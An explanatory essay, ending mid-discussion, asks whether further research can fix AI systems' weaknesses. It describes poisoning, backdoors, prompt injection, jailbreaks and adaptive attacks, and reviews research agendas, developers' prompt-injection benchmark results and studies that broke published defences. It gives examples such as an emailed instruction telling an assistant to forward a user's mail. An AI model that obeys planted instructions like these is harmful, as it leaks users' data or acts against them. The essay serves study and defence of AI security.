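# Can more AI research fix the vulnerabilities of AI systems? Securing AI and using AI for cyber defence

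## Protecting AI systems and using AI to protect networks

Computer security is the practice of protecting computers, networks and the data on them from people who want to steal from them, misuse them or stop them working. Attackers and defenders both use artificial intelligence (AI) as a tool, and AI systems are themselves targets.

A single bank fraud can involve AI as the attacker's tool, the defender's tool and the target. The fraudster has a chatbot write an email in the style of the victim's bank. The victim's mail provider runs a spam filter, a program that has learned from old messages what junk mail looks like. The bank's website has an AI assistant that answers customers' first questions, and it becomes a target if the fraudster tries to trick it into giving away someone's account details. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency,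 writes about securing AI, the uses it has in mind include first-line customer service and balancing the load on a power grid, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.

*Security of AI* is the work of protecting AI systems against deliberate attack. *AI for cyber defence* is the work of using AI to protect computers and networks, for example by detecting intrusions. People who plan research often list the two together, and they commonly propose that further AI research will remove AI's current weaknesses.

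Some attacks on AI systems have no bearing on that proposal. A trained model's weights are numbers stored in a file, which a thief who breaks into the computer can copy like any other file. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) points out that encrypting the weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. The harder attacks exploit what *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. A model learns its decision rules from training examples, without anyone writing them down, and those rules can be wrong in cases the developers never checked.

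### How people attack a trained model

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by what the attacker wants: to make a system unavailable, to make it give wrong answers, or to get private information out of it. They also sort attacks by whether they happen while the model is being trained or after it is deployed.

An *evasion attack* changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it, without changing the model itself. In well-known cases, small changes to an image made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Formally, given a model f and an original input x, the attacker looks for an x′ within a small distance ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x).

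*Poisoning* is tampering with a model's training data to change its later behaviour. If a spammer slips advertisements into the training messages marked as legitimate, a spam filter learns to let similar ones through. The largest models' training data includes text from the open internet, where anyone can publish.

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase or a small pattern in the corner of an image. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test will probably miss the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues note that to plant a backdoor through the training data and use it, an attacker needs access to that data and must later be able to put the trigger into an input.

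*Prompt injection* is an attack on language models, the systems behind chatbots. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward all the others to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the hidden instruction as one run of text, and it may act on both.

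In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user, who writes input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Developers have more reason to build in refusals as models become more capable, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that these protections have themselves become a target. They use slightly different terms from those above, calling attacks by the user "direct prompting" and reserving "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that arrive through a document or a web page. Readers of the technical literature will therefore see "prompt injection" used in both senses.

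### Static evaluation and adaptive attack

Anyone who builds a defence against these attacks has to test it. In a *static evaluation*, the tester runs a fixed set of attacks and counts how many succeed. An *adaptive attack* is one designed or adjusted to defeat a particular defence.

In an invented example, a spam filter stops 99 of the 100 junk messages in a test set, so the *attack success rate* per attempt is 1 per cent. A spammer then sends a hundred different versions of one message to the same mailbox. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one arrives, which is the success rate per target, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A real spammer should do better, because the tries need not be independent. Someone who learns which version got through can base the next one on it. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader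 knows whether it counts attempts or targets, and how many tries the attacker had.

An attacker's knowledge matters as well as their persistence. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers, and grey-box if it falls in between. They count adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows the defences, as white-box, although a black-box attacker can also adapt through trial and error.

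White-box attacks assume knowledge that few real attackers may have. Vassilev and colleagues grant that this assumption is very strong and regard black-box attacks as the most practical, but they study white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case. A defence that holds against people who know all about it should also hold against people who know less. Passing a static test doesn't support the same conclusion, because criminals can use attacks that aren't in the test set. A static test is still worth running first because it can expose a bad defence with little effort, but further testing is needed if the defence passes.

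### Why a learned defence has two roles at once

A *learned defence* is a security tool whose decisions come from a model trained on data, not from hand-written rules. Spam filters, malware scanners and intrusion detectors can all work this way. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Research* (Ntalampiras, Misuraca and Rossel, 2023), a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists eleven families of methods, from simple decision trees to several types of neural network, and matches ten of them to intrusion detection.

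In broad terms, a learned intrusion detector monitors the traffic on a network and computes a set of numbers for each connection, such as how long it lasted and how much data went each way. A model turns these numbers into a score, and if the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm or cuts the connection. The machines it protects depend on the score being right for hostile traffic, but the senders of that traffic want it to be wrong.

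The detector is thus both a tool for cyber defence and an AI system that needs securing. An attacker can evade it by changing the traffic until its score falls below the threshold. An attacker may also be able to poison it, because owners retrain detectors on recent traffic as their networks change, and outsiders produce some of that traffic. If either method works, the attack gets through. The owner may then be worse off than with no detector, if staff trusted it and stopped checking the traffic themselves.

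Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006 and 2008, both against security tools. The 2006 attack targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms (patterns used to recognise them), and the 2008 attack targeted a spam email classifier. Since then researchers have poisoned malware classifiers, detectors of malicious PDF files and Android apps, and systems that look for anomalies in network traffic. They have also shown evasion attacks against a similar range of tools, including network intrusion detectors. This research shows that the attacks are possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often criminals use them when stealing a password may be enough.

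Hand-written rules are also vulnerable, because a malware author who knows a rule can write code that evades it. Machine learning adds two weaknesses. An outsider can change the rule itself by tampering with the training data, and the system's decision boundary was not deliberately designed and is hard to inspect.

Learned detectors can also fail without being tricked. Decision trees learn from past incidents, and Ntalampiras and colleagues write that most of them therefore fail to detect kinds of attack that were not in the training data. An attacker can get past such a detector by using a new kind of attack. More data would help with this, but it is less clear that it would help against an attacker who studies the detector and adapts.

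### How the two agendas came to stand side by side

In June 2019, the US government's subcommittee on Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) and its counterpart for machine learning and AI held an early official workshop on AI and cybersecurity, over three days at College Park, Maryland. NITRD's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Workshop* lists two aims, using AI to improve security and improving the security of AI. According to Vanderbilt University's *Final Report* (2020) on the grant that paid for participants' travel, the first morning covered AI for security and the afternoon covered the security of AI. After each talk, groups of six to eight people brainstormed needs and opportunities, then drafted sections of the workshop's report.

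Two reports followed, a summary in March 2020 and a longer technical one in June. The summary, NITRD's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020), argues that AI systems need to be secure, and that part of the job is to understand what security would mean for them. It adds that AI could alter the balance between attackers and defenders, because it can finish in seconds analyses that otherwise take days or weeks. The participants therefore concluded that the nation needs "substantial research investment in both AI and cybersecurity".

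That last step needs more support. If a technology is important and insecure, the remedy could be research, but it could also be stricter engineering or keeping the technology out of critical systems for a while. The longer report, reproduced in a Vanderbilt University document, gives part of the missing reason. Its contributors saw a pressing need for ways to verify AI components formally, that is, to prove that a component meets a stated specification. They added that correctness in AI is not purely a matter of logic, since every component involves noise and uncertainty that someone has to bound. Where no adequate method exists, buyers can't make up for it through diligence, and research is at least the natural place to look for one. The participants were also careful about using AI for defence. They wrote that AI could "in principle" counter attacks as they occur, and that deploying it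 safely would first require understanding the implications of its actions.

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published Ben Buchanan's *A National Security Research Agenda for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. Buchanan thought that researchers had already specified many of the technical questions well and were making promising progress on them, so he wrote for national security policymakers. The agenda's four parts cover offense, defense, adversarial learning (the weaknesses of machine-learning systems and of the data they depend on) and overarching questions about strategy. One of his concerns was that if machines quicken the pace of cyber operations, officials may have to decide fast on incomplete information and may misread what the other side is doing.

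In ENISA's June 2023 report, Ntalampiras and colleagues set out to identify research needs both in AI for cybersecurity and in securing AI. ENISA intended to present five of these needs as proposals for policy and funding by the EU and its member states. In 2022, the agency had reviewed 44 research projects, programmes and initiatives on cybersecurity and AI, most of them EU-funded, and asked whether the investment had enabled Europe to make progress. Ntalampiras and colleagues report a narrower finding, that most of the projects concentrated on machine learning. They suggest that the market may see particular promise in machine learning, or that public funders may have neglected the rest of AI.

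NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a general catalogue of security outcomes for organisations to aim for, and a "profile" adapts it to one field. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile with three focus areas: securing AI system components ("Secure"), conducting AI-enabled cyber defence ("Defend") and thwarting AI-enabled attacks ("Thwart"). Each corresponds to one of the three roles. Earlier planners divided the subject differently, especially in how they treated attackers' use of AI.

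| Agenda | AI as target | AI as defender's tool | AI as attacker's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| NITRD workshop, 2019 | Improving the security of AI | Using AI to improve security | No heading of its own; a sub-item under using AI to improve security |
| CSET, 2020 | Adversarial learning | Defense | Offense |
| Ntalampiras and colleagues, 2023 | Securing AI | AI in cybersecurity | No heading of its own; a topic under securing AI |
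| NIST, 2025 | Secure | Defend | Thwart |

NIST has not finalised its draft a year after publishing it. The agency took comments until 30 January 2026 and received more than 1,400. At a working session in April, it proposed dropping the draft's ranking of security tasks by priority. Priorities differ between a hospital and a shop, and they date quickly. NIST wrote in its discussion essay, "Today's AI priorities may be normal business practices in the near future".

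The same essay records a more important disagreement, over whether AI needs its own security practices. For many tasks, the draft had noted only that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Stakeholders felt strongly that NIST should build on existing practice rather than invent a separate discipline for AI. Some commenters replied that language models bring dangers that standard controls cannot fully handle, including prompt attacks and risks in the training data. NIST preferred to say that it had identified no AI-specific considerations for a given task, which is more exact but does not settle the dispute. If the first group is right, a good part of AI's insecurity comes from organisations not doing what they already know how to do, but if the second is right, some of these weaknesses have no adequate remedy yet.

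In August 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2026) summarised a January meeting on the draft profile to inform the next version. The project's web page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and shows no final text. The new initials reflect a change in government terminology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies still wrote "AI".

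NIST is also revising its taxonomy of attacks. In a bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft new edition that focuses on agentic systems, which take actions as well as giving answers. It has a separate index of attacks on these systems. Prompt injection can do more harm through an assistant that can send email or run programs than through one that can only give answers. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

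NIST's profile guides organisations in managing AI's security risks, whether or not they use AI yet. The other three agendas focus mainly on research, either calling for funding or setting out questions to answer. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning that had already appeared on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. They also report that widely used learning algorithms still lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can give for some of their methods. Many existing defences, they report, have been adopted because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

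Whether more research is an adequate remedy for AI's weaknesses depends largely on what counts as adequate. One standard is that attacks on AI systems stop working. A lower standard, which a defence could meet even if some attacks still worked, is that attacks cost the attacker more than they bring in.

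## The case that more AI research is the remedy

The argument that research can bring AI systems up to one of these standards has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The weaknesses of AI systems belong to the present methods of building and training them, not to learning from data as such.
2. Researchers have studied these weaknesses too little.
3. Where researchers have studied a weakness directly, they have already reduced it.
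4. Therefore, more study will reduce the weaknesses to an acceptable level.

The argument is inductive. Past reductions in the success rate of attacks are a reason to expect further ones, but they don't establish that the rate will fall to an acceptable level, which the conclusion requires. The acceptable level also depends on the task. If one planted instruction in five hundred misleads an email assistant, a company may let it draft replies but not pay invoices.

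### What people mean by "more AI research"

Official bodies that call for more AI research mostly mean research on AI security, which directly studies poisoning, prompt injection and the other attacks. Participants in the 2019 NITRD workshop took this view. The most prominent backers of this approach today are three US government bodies that are jointly setting up a programme called AI Forge: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military; the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities; and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST.

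Other people expect general progress in AI to make systems more secure. They reason that a model that understands a web page better will also be better at distinguishing its user's request from a sentence that a stranger has planted in the page. None of the four agendas described earlier rests on this expectation, which seems to be more an assumption behind product announcements than a worked-out position. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, its employee Boris Cherny called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It is unclear from the remark whether the improvement came from general ability or special training. DARPA rejects the idea that general progress is enough. In *AI Forge*, its guide for university researchers, the agency argues that the fast commercial work on general capabilities creates a need for parallel research on security.

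A newer proposal is to have AI systems do the research, and some companies already automate part of it. OpenAI's GPT-Red model writes attacks on the company's other models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Ads Dawson of the security company Dreadnode builds automated tools that look for vulnerabilities in AI systems, according to his biography in the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026). Both examples automate the search for weaknesses, which is a different task from finding a lasting repair. Attackers can automate their searches too.

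If general progress in AI is enough to fix the vulnerabilities, governments need not fund AI security research separately. If AI security needs direct study, someone has to pay for it, and automating the research would shift some of the spending from salaries to computing power.

### Adversarial training

The best technical support for the first premise comes from a method called *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on attacks made against it so that it learns to resist them. To see why it might work, it helps to look at what ordinary training does. Ordinary training searches for the settings θ of a model that make its average error as small as possible:

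min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. E is the average over the training data. The formula does not account for inputs that someone has altered on purpose, so a model can do very well by this measure and still fail on an input x′ very close to x.

In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave adversarial training its standard form, which adds a second step inside the first:

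min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change to the input, and ε is the largest change allowed. For each training example, the inner "max" finds the allowed change that does the most damage. The outer "min" then adjusts the model so that these worst changes do as little damage as possible.

In practice a program can seldom find the worst change, so it approximates. It takes a batch of examples and alters each one in several small steps in directions that raise the loss, keeping the total change within ε. It then updates the model on the altered examples, paired with their correct answers, and repeats the process with a new batch. It has to compute new attacks each time because the model has changed. With ten steps per attack, training takes about eleven times as much computing as usual.

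For a very simple model, one can work out the effect by hand. Suppose a spam filter adds up 100 faint clues, each with a weight of 0.1, and blocks any message that scores above zero. A spammer who can shift every clue by up to 0.2 in their favour can lower the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2, so a message that scored 1.5 gets through. If the filter instead relies on four strong clues, each with a weight of 0.5, the same spammer can lower the score by only 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and a message that scored 1.5 stays blocked. In general, a spammer who can shift each clue by up to ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training penalises that sum, so it pushes the filter towards a few strong clues.

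Both filters are learned from data, and they differ because of what their training rewarded, so the weakness comes from the training method. The second filter may catch less ordinary spam because it ignores 96 clues. It is also protected only against the changes included in the inner step, so a spammer who can shift a clue by 0.9 beats it too.

Language models are harder to protect this way because an attacker who plants instructions in a web page can write anything, and no simple distance separates a harmless page from a hostile one. Developers can still apply the same idea by training on large collections of attack texts instead of setting an ε. But the "max" then covers only the attacks somebody has thought of, and the model may or may not resist others.

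### How neglected is the subject?

People usually support the second premise with a figure. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET and a former head of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, estimated that only around 1 per cent of AI research spending went to security. CSET reported his estimate in an early, undated commentary that called the share "simply far too low" but did not explain how he had arrived at it. The estimate is best treated as an informed guess from the period when the first research agendas appeared.

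A more recent ratio looks much worse. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) reports that for every 400 dollars the world invests each year in advancing AI capabilities, about one dollar goes to philanthropically funded research on AI safety and security. The Forum is a French organisation that brings together governments, companies and researchers. The paper's reference note bases the ratio on "hundreds of billions" of dollars a year for capabilities and about 200 million for philanthropically funded research. These figures do not quite match the ratio, since 400 times 200 million is 80 billion, and an investment of 300 billion would make the ratio 1,500 to 1.

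The ratio depends heavily on what is counted. It compares investment from all sources with charitable grants alone, leaving out government funding and what AI companies spend on securing their own products. The Paris Peace Forum itself describes several public programmes, including a Canadian one of about 27 million Canadian dollars for AI safety research. On the other hand, the 200 million covers AI safety as a whole, and almost none of it goes to work that combines AI and cybersecurity. One in 400 is a quarter of 1 per cent, but this does not show that the share has fallen since Matheny's estimate, because the two figures measure different things.

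Vassilev and colleagues counted thousands of papers on the subject, so it is also hard to call it neglected. The premise is more plausible as a claim about which questions get attention. The Paris Peace Forum thinks the problem is less a shortage of money than how funders allocate it. It consulted researchers and funders in ten countries, who described proposals that fell between AI and cybersecurity and were too applied for research funders but too immature for anyone else. A representative of a US foundation said that five months from call for proposals to payment was probably the best case. A researcher in Switzerland said, "We already broadly know what we need to study", and saw the lack of shared facilities for reproducible work as the obstacle.

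The Paris Peace Forum focuses mainly on research that anticipates how attackers will use AI, so its findings apply only indirectly to the weaknesses of AI systems themselves. Some of the new funding addresses those weaknesses more directly. The Forum notes that the European Commission's July 2026 action plan includes a first funding topic on the robustness of models against adversarial attacks.

### AI Forge and the search for priorities

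The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA, working with CAISI and NSF, lead a technology programme on interpretability (understanding why a model does what it does), control, and adversarial robustness. At a workshop in January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies agreed on a list of research challenges. The resulting programme, AI Forge, launched in June with fifteen challenges, five for each subject, and a plan to revise them every six months. NSF announced a forum of universities, companies and government bodies to fund and manage fast-paced projects, led by university teams with access to the companies' models and computing power. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute.

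The case for public money is that private industry has too little incentive to develop the AI that national security users need, which must work when lives depend on it and pass strict certification. DARPA argues that such problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", so companies concentrate on other things and leave them "underfunded and under-explored".

The five robustness challenges give a good idea of what directed research would involve:

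- *Compromised training data.* DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of training data collected from the whole internet, and notes that a very small number of manipulated files can plant a backdoor. It wants methods that limit how much any suspect portion of the data can influence a model, and tests that reveal a backdoor even if nobody can find the poisoned files.
- *Adaptive attackers.* An attacker's AI system might probe a target thousands of times a second. Researchers are to build defences that recognise probing and respond to it while the system goes on working.
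- *Groups of AI agents.* If an attacker takes over one agent, it can feed false information to the others. The group needs rules of cooperation that still work when some members are untrustworthy.
- *Continual learning.* A system that keeps learning from new data gives an attacker a permanent way in. Researchers would have to tell an ordinary change in the data from a deliberate one and make the model unlearn hostile inputs without full retraining.
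- *Measurement.* Officials who certify systems need tests, including tests under adaptive attack, whose results they can repeat and trust.

These challenges have different standards of success. For adaptive attackers, the goal is to make attacks require more computing power and money. For groups of agents, the goal is much more ambitious, to design systems that cannot be manipulated into catastrophic failure. For training data, DARPA has largely given up on removing the weakness at its source and hopes to contain the effects. That counts against the first premise, at least for models that learn from the open internet.

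The claim about incentives is stronger for some challenges than for others. It is plausible that no company will soon earn much from proving a limit on the influence of poisoned data. Companies have a stronger incentive to prevent prompt injection, because it hinders products they want to sell now. Anthropic calls preventing it "one of our highest priorities" and has published detailed results.

NSF has also sought priorities from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and held a meeting at NSF's request in Washington on 20 and 21 April 2026. One of the seven sessions was on defining "AI security" and distinguishing it from both traditional cybersecurity and AI safety, and another was on which established security principles carry over to AI. The agenda also lists a talk by Anita Nikolich of the University of Illinois on "Why we need to shorten research cycles",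 a complaint similar to the one the Paris Peace Forum heard about slow funding. D’Amico (2026) wrote in May, in *Securing AI Systems*, that the meeting would inform an issue paper on research priorities and gaps. The field has thousands of papers but still needed a session on its definition, which gives some support to the view that its effort has been poorly directed.

### Developers' results on prompt injection

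The third premise, that direct study has already reduced the weaknesses, is the one published figures can test best. Developers now report how often prompt injection succeeds against their models. They publish these figures in system cards, the documents on abilities and risks that accompany a release.

Even the leading model performed poorly in 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten tries and 63 per cent with a hundred. Rates against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went as high as 92 per cent. If the tries on Opus 4.5 had been independent, an attacker with a hundred would have succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. The lower actual rate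 suggests that the model resisted some attacks almost completely and was weak against others.

In February 2026 the results for Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the task. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts failed in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, 78.6 per cent of targets had been compromised, or 57.1 per cent with additional safeguards.

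The most detailed figures come from the system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through trial and error, and allowed 200 attempts on each scenario. For web browsing, it used attacks by professional testers and allowed ten attempts. The "probes" in the table are programs that inspect incoming material for planted instructions. "Auto mode" adds a second program that blocks the model's dangerous actions. Each cell gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one did. All the figures are for models that reason at length before they answer.

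| Setting | Safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.31%; 7 of 40 | 0.45%; 8 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 |
| Coding | Probes | 2.09%; 15 of 40 | 0.09%; 5 of 40 | 0.41%; 11 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | None | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 2.25%; 4 of 14 | 0.82%; 4 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Probes | 5.11%; 8 of 14 | 1.46%; 4 of 14 | 0.46%; 3 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
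| Browsing | None | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.93%; 9 of 129 | 29.7%; 71 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 |
| Browsing | Auto mode | 0.08%; 1 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 only two months earlier, so the improvement within one line of models was fast as well as large. The remaining risk looks smaller when counted by attempt than by scenario. Only 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded, but an attacker who kept trying broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios. Finding no successful attacks in the 129 browsing scenarios also does not prove that the true rate is zero. If those scenarios were a fair sample of the situations that matter, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent of scenarios, at 95 per cent confidence.

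Anthropic also compares its models with other companies' on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark grew out of a public competition, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose organisers included staff of several AI companies and of the British and American government institutes that test AI. Participants tried to plant instructions that would make an AI agent leak private data, destroy files or send money, and the benchmark reuses 1,130 of their attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeded within fifteen attempts in 2.0 per cent of cases against Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark, which did best among the other companies' models, and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

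The fall from 33.6 per cent in ten attempts to 2.0 per cent in fifteen is not a measured improvement between 2025 and 2026, because the benchmarks differ. Anthropic had stopped using an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The newer benchmark is also static, since its attacks predate Opus 5. The Shade tests come closer to an adaptive attack, but in the coding test the attacking program had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5. However, Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom get to practise on the exact situation they will face, and that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection.

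Results from different developers are even harder to compare. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card relied on an internal evaluation, and Meta publishes no such card for its open Llama models. In August 2026 OpenAI added results for GPT-5.6. Its strongest version, Sol, failed on about 0.05 per cent of the direct attacks that GPT-Red wrote, TechRepublic reported. Attacks that arrived through outside content succeeded on average 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna.

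Greater capability may help a model resist attacks, but these figures show that it is not the only factor, so general progress is unlikely to be enough. In OpenAI's test of attacks through outside content, the strongest version did worst. On the Gray Swan benchmark the order was reversed. Anthropic found that attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 20.0 per cent of the time against Sol, 30.4 per cent against Terra and 43.9 per cent against Luna. Sol did hardly better there than its predecessor GPT-5.5, at 20.8 per cent. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 71 browsing scenarios, compared with nine for the less capable Sonnet 5.

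Work aimed directly at security has had better results. Auto mode cut the number of browsing scenarios in which attacks succeeded from 71 to none for Mythos 5 and from 81 to one for Opus 4.8, comparing each model with and without the safeguards. This is the clearest evidence for the third premise, but it is evidence about programs placed around a model, and much less about whether researchers can fix the model itself. The large difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 without safeguards suggests that they can at least improve it, though the two models differ in so many ways that we cannot credit security training with all of the gain.

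The gains seem to have held through the autumn. A review of Anthropic's September models, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, says that their robustness to indirect prompt injection improved. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But progress against one kind of attack evidently doesn't always carry over to another. In tests without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison.

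Whether the remaining rates are acceptable depends on how easily an attacker can try again. On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeds about 0.2 per cent of the time. But Anthropic notes that one hidden instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads it. If 10,000 unprotected agents visited such a page and each had a 0.2 per cent chance of following the instruction, about twenty would do so, and the attacker would have needed only one page. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, in The Decoder, notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. For a defender who accepts that, the useful measure is what compromised agents are able to do.

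## The case that research has not delivered security

Researchers have studied attacks on machine learning for more than a decade, and other researchers have broken most of the defences they built. Sceptics see this record as evidence that more study will not bring security. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the case most bluntly in the full title of *Position*, which says that research on attacks against language models "is not making any progress". They work in the field themselves, and two of the four, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, have spent much of the past decade breaking other people's defences.

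Rando and colleagues start with the simplest version of the problem. An attacker may change each pixel of an image by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for most people to notice, and the classifier should still name the object correctly. Researchers agree on what counts as success, and a program can check it. Yet Rando and colleagues consider even this "toy" problem largely unsolved. They argue that language models have made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, so another decade of work may also fail to produce meaningful progress.

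### How language models made the problems harder

Jailbreaks show why the problems are harder to define. A misread stop sign is plainly an error, but a jailbreak succeeds when a model gives a "harmful" answer, and there is no formal definition of harmful. Early studies checked replies for set phrases. Researchers now mostly use a second language model as the judge, but it also makes mistakes, and attackers may be able to fool it. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while making the same mistakes. It is also unclear which inputs should count as attacks. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the user gains nothing, but a simple count would include the reply as a jailbreak.

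A program can often check whether a prompt injection succeeded, for example by checking whether an agent sent the attacker's email, but the worst attack is hard to find. With an image, a program can calculate how a slight change to each pixel affects the model's error, then use that to adjust the image until the model fails badly. Text can't be changed in such small steps, so automated methods miss attacks that people find by hand, and adversarial training has to rely largely on attacks that developers already know.

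In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an AI attacker to generate new injections against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and added the successful ones to the model's training. The attacker kept returning to two templates that worked. Training reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks of kinds the model had not seen from 33.3 to 19.6 per cent. But the success rate of one of those kinds rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent, and an adaptive attack still worked in 40 per cent of cases.

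Rando and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of evaluation with data poisoning. Measuring the effect of poisoned data rigorously requires training the same model with and without it and comparing the two. That is practical for a small image classifier, but one training run of a leading language model can cost millions of dollars. Such models also go through several stages of training, and a later stage can overwrite what the model learned in an earlier one. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so an outside researcher who repeats a test may be testing a different system.

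### The broken defences of 2017 to 2020

The sceptics' view grew out of research on image classifiers, where new defences were repeatedly broken. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten of the methods they examined for detecting manipulated images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from a single conference. Seven seemed strong because they hid or scrambled the slope that attack programs follow, but images that fooled the classifiers still existed. By estimating the slope in other ways, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Developers responded by testing against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested, and the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all in 2020. Even so, in *On Adaptive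 Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they selected. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise for language models. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it attacked twelve defences of four types:

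- *Prompting.* Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds a passage that a program has optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
- *Training.* Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to ignore injected instructions.
- *Filtering.* Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe.
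- *Secret knowledge.* Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, MELON concludes that the incoming text caused them.

Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks in four ways, each a cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result and revising the best attempts. Gradient methods estimate which wording changes will push the model towards the attacker's goal, but they were unreliable, and the team used them only against RPO. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model is rewarded for success and improves with practice. In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth method was a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in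 prizes.

The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

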